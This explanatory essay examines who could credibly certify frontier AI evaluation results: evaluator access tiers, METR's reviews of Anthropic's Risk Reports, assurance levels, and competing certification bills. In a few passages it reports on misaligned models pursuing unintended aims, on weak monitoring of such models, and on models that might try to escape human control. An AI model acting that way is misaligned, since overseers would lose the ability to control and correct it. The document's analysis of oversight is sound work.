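| 1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

A developer can give black-box evaluators a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but they have to trust that the developer prepared it well. An outsider whose signature could hold up a launch would need the third level, because otherwise they couldn't try to bring out abilities the developer had missed. They would also need time to use it. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although some outside assessments last more than 20 working days.

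The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access and accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards, in that order, to their three levels of access. On that reading, a developer could give outsiders only black-box access and still call it appropriate.

Companies have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator could leak a model's design, use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan an attack, or carry know-how to a rival it also evaluates. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

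Anthropic has begun to sort its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the first do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact details from their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. METR is in the third tier. It has similar publishing rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but it can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

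SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, is in the first of the three tiers. So the reviewer whose work bears most directly on a biological threshold has the least access and needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

### What outside review has added so far

This year METR has published three reviews of sections of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Each time it agreed that the risk was low but disputed something important in Anthropic's argument. None of the reviews covered cyber or biological scores, so they are better evidence about outside review than about thresholds for those capabilities.

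METR wrote in its review of the February report that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. The survey was small, offered few answer choices, and asked staff for judgements that people are known to make badly. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had simply signed a statement that it agreed, readers would not have known about the survey's weaknesses or METR's reliance on later evidence.

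The October review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

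Nobody could have reached that last judgement from the public report, which is the best argument for letting outsiders see the private one. If the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to do much damage, the assurance may not hold for its successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as fairly lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, and to its credit did neither. But if it had vetoed the review, readers would never have learned about it.

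The terms had improved by November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. This judgment about the threshold comes closest to the one an auditor of a cyber or biological result would have to make.

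METR's readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's pilot study of four companies earlier in the year, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), reported that redactions had removed nothing important beyond what the text noted. Deeper access seems to have improved METR's view of the evidence but worsened its readers' view.

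Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers can't develop either if only a few insiders can see the evidence. The objection is weaker for cyber capabilities, since an auditor can check whether a model completed a simulated attack. Biology falls in between, because there are tests with clear scores but no agreement on what the scores mean.

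### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Even the highest level doesn't mean that the model is safe, because an auditor could conclude with great confidence that it is dangerous.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they can conclude | Can anyone do it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rely heavily on what the company tells them | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | Yes, it is the best of current practice |
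| 2 | See more private information and rely less on the company's word | Something about risks across the company as well | Yes, as a near-term goal |
| 3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company | More than at level 2, but they can't rule out serious deception | No |
| 4 | Take the least for granted | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | No |

For Larch, a level 1 auditor might confirm that the model the company supplied had completed the attack in three of twenty attempts. The auditor would probably have to take the company's word that it had supplied the right model and that there were no other runs.

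Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every developer within about a year of the leaders, and the second for the leaders. They also set conditions for every level. Auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's, and should state the assumptions behind each finding. A finding should lapse when one of its assumptions fails. The company may correct factual errors but must not influence the conclusions.

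Auditors also need oversight, so the paper proposes accrediting them and creating an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that already evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit from a larger market for audits, though they would also face the new supervision.

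### A government body

Government examiners can demand files that a private auditor can only request, and a developer can't fire the examiners for being difficult. Examiners also have a better claim than any company or auditor to decide how much risk the public should bear.

ARI would therefore start with government examiners alone, including a permanent team modelled on the Federal Reserve's team for supervising the largest banks. It expects the government to be able to keep enough expertise, but probably not enough people to examine every developer continuously. Private verifiers would join only where an official had certified that there were enough qualified ones. The government and a verifier chosen by the developer would then both examine each type of risk. Later, two private verifiers would do so, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government.

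The assigned verifier is the best feature of this plan. A developer could still choose a lenient verifier, but a second verifier that it didn't choose would examine the same risk, and any marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. ARI also proposes that the government carry out some examinations itself in every area so that its staff keep their skills.

A government can also misuse its power. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 came with no systematic evaluation, and ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria. ARI would let an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan, would give officials more time. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from her office, a provisional order could last 45 days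 and a final one 90, but the government would have to state its reasons and, if the developer asked, defend them at a hearing.

The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under ARI's rule, either the dispute would have gone before a judge within the first three days or the order would have ended. Under the FRONTIER Act, the controls could still have lasted 18 days, but Anthropic would have known the grounds for the order and what it had to do to get it lifted.

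Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he publicly called in June for the government to have the power to block releases. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that a draft bill Anthropic later shared with Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for using that power. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

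### Three plans for certification

Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, would rely much more on private bodies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing a model.

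| | FRONTIER Act | ARI | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, above certain sizes | Yes, above certain sizes | No |
| Who examines them? | Licensed private verifiers | The government, perhaps joined later by accredited private verifiers | Licensed private bodies |
| Who judges whether their safeguards are good enough? | The private verifier | The government | The private body |
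| Does passing protect them from lawsuits? | Not mentioned | No | Yes, over customers' misuse |

The third row matters most. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier hired by the developer would assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The verifier would have to weigh possible deaths against new medicines or economic growth, which is a political judgement, not a technical one. ARI proposes a better division of responsibility, in which private verifiers could check whether a developer follows its framework but could never decide whether the framework is strict enough.

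Ball's plan would give companies a certificate that blocks lawsuits, so more of them may accept scrutiny without a long fight in Congress. But that certificate would be worth a lot of money, and developers would have a strong incentive to choose the body that granted it most easily. The government could revoke that body's licence, but only after noticing the problem.

Both of the other plans use training compute to decide who is covered, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. ARI concedes that models trained with less may eventually match today's leading ones, and the FRONTIER Act would not count those as frontier models. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but, according to the summary, not lower it. Once a developer has trained one model that meets the threshold, ARI would cover all of its model-related safety practices. ARI would also have the regulator adjust the threshold as it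 becomes less useful.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own audit requirements, including the one in Illinois. ARI would let states demand more.

### Dividing the signatures

No candidate can truthfully certify everything in an evaluation report, but several could each certify a part of it.

| Statement | Who signs | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The testers ran the test as described | The evaluators | The settings and the record of every run |
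| The result places the model below the threshold | An independent auditor | Enough access and time to try to prove the developer wrong |
| Release is acceptable | A named officer who can stop it | Both earlier statements, and evidence about the safeguards |
| The threshold itself is strict enough | A government body | The developer's framework, and authority to reject it |

Under this arrangement, Larch's engineers would sign for the result, three successes in twenty attempts. The auditor would refuse to sign the second statement because the model had completed the attack. The officer could still release Larch with safeguards, but everyone would see that the release depended on those safeguards rather than on a low score.

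Each person might blame the next for an error. If the testers stopped every run too early, the engineers could say they had followed instructions, the auditor could say the instructions came from the company, and the officer could say the auditor had signed. The auditor's statement should therefore cover the quality of the elicitation as well as the arithmetic. The officer's statement should list who declined to sign and why.

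Some statements would have to be narrower. An auditor of a biological result may be able to certify only that a particular set of tests found no significant uplift. For misalignment, Cotra's objection suggests that nobody should sign the second statement yet. Leaving it unsigned would be more honest, though more would then depend on the officer's decision.

### Can a review matter if it can't stop a release?

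Gyges points out that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a company can't opt out of oversight that the law requires. A reviewer who knows they could lose access may soften a criticism, and the company can deploy the model anyway.

Public criticism still has some effect. After reviewing the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, though this would change only the report and not the decision to release a model. Criticism can also come too late. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later, which would have been too late to block their release even if METR had the power to do so.

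Giving a private auditor a veto would create another problem, because a company paid by the developer would be making decisions for the public. Under the FRONTIER Act's compromise, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Most disputes about thresholds would never reach that level, since an auditor who doubted that Larch was below its biological threshold could hardly call a catastrophe imminent.

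ARI's rule covers more of these cases because it would halt development or deployment until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. One stubborn examiner could then hold up a harmless product. For a model the developer hosts, it may be enough to refer the dispute to officials, who can have the model withdrawn later. The halt makes more sense before a developer publishes a model's weights.

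### Lies, carelessness and honest mistakes

Larch's testers could give readers a wrong result in three ways. They could lie, by writing down two successes when they had seen three. They could be careless, by stopping every run at 10 million tokens when they knew that models needed 30 million. Or they could do everything properly and be unlucky, since a model exactly at the limit would pass the 40-attempt test described earlier about 3 per cent of the time by chance.

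The proposals treat the three differently. If the law punished them all alike, competent people would refuse to sign, and those who did sign would have a reason to hide their mistakes.

| | False statement | Careless work | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Prohibited in verifiers' reports | Not specified, though licensing rules could cover it | No specific protection |
| ARI | Penalties for knowingly false filings about automated research | Verifiers become liable once the public depends mainly on them | Protection for developers that correct their own filings in good faith |
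| Ball | The developer loses its protection from lawsuits | It loses the protection only for recklessness or gross negligence | The protection remains |
| Brundage and colleagues | The auditor could lose its accreditation | Legal protection only for auditors who follow best practice | Protection for auditing in good faith |

These protections cover different people. Brundage and colleagues want to protect auditors and safety researchers, who might otherwise face legal trouble for probing a model. Ball would protect the developer. ARI might protect verifiers, but only while government examiners were checking the same risks and could catch dangers that a careless verifier missed. It would withdraw that protection as the government did less of the checking.

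The FRONTIER Act has the largest fines. A developer that broke the bill's rules on audits or verification could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million over a year. That is about 7 per cent of $5 billion, the revenue at which the bill's strictest duties begin. The summary lists no comparable fine for a verifier that misrepresents its findings, so the verifier's main penalty might be losing its licence.

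A person who signed honestly and carefully should not be punished if the result turns out to be wrong. That doesn't mean the developer should be immune from lawsuits. If Larch helped a criminal shut down a hospital, the hospital's losses would be the same whether the testers had lied or been unlucky, and the company that profited from the model is better able to bear them than the patients. Under Ball's plan, a certified developer could avoid paying unless it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. ARI would give it no such protection, so a court could still order it to pay under ordinary state law.
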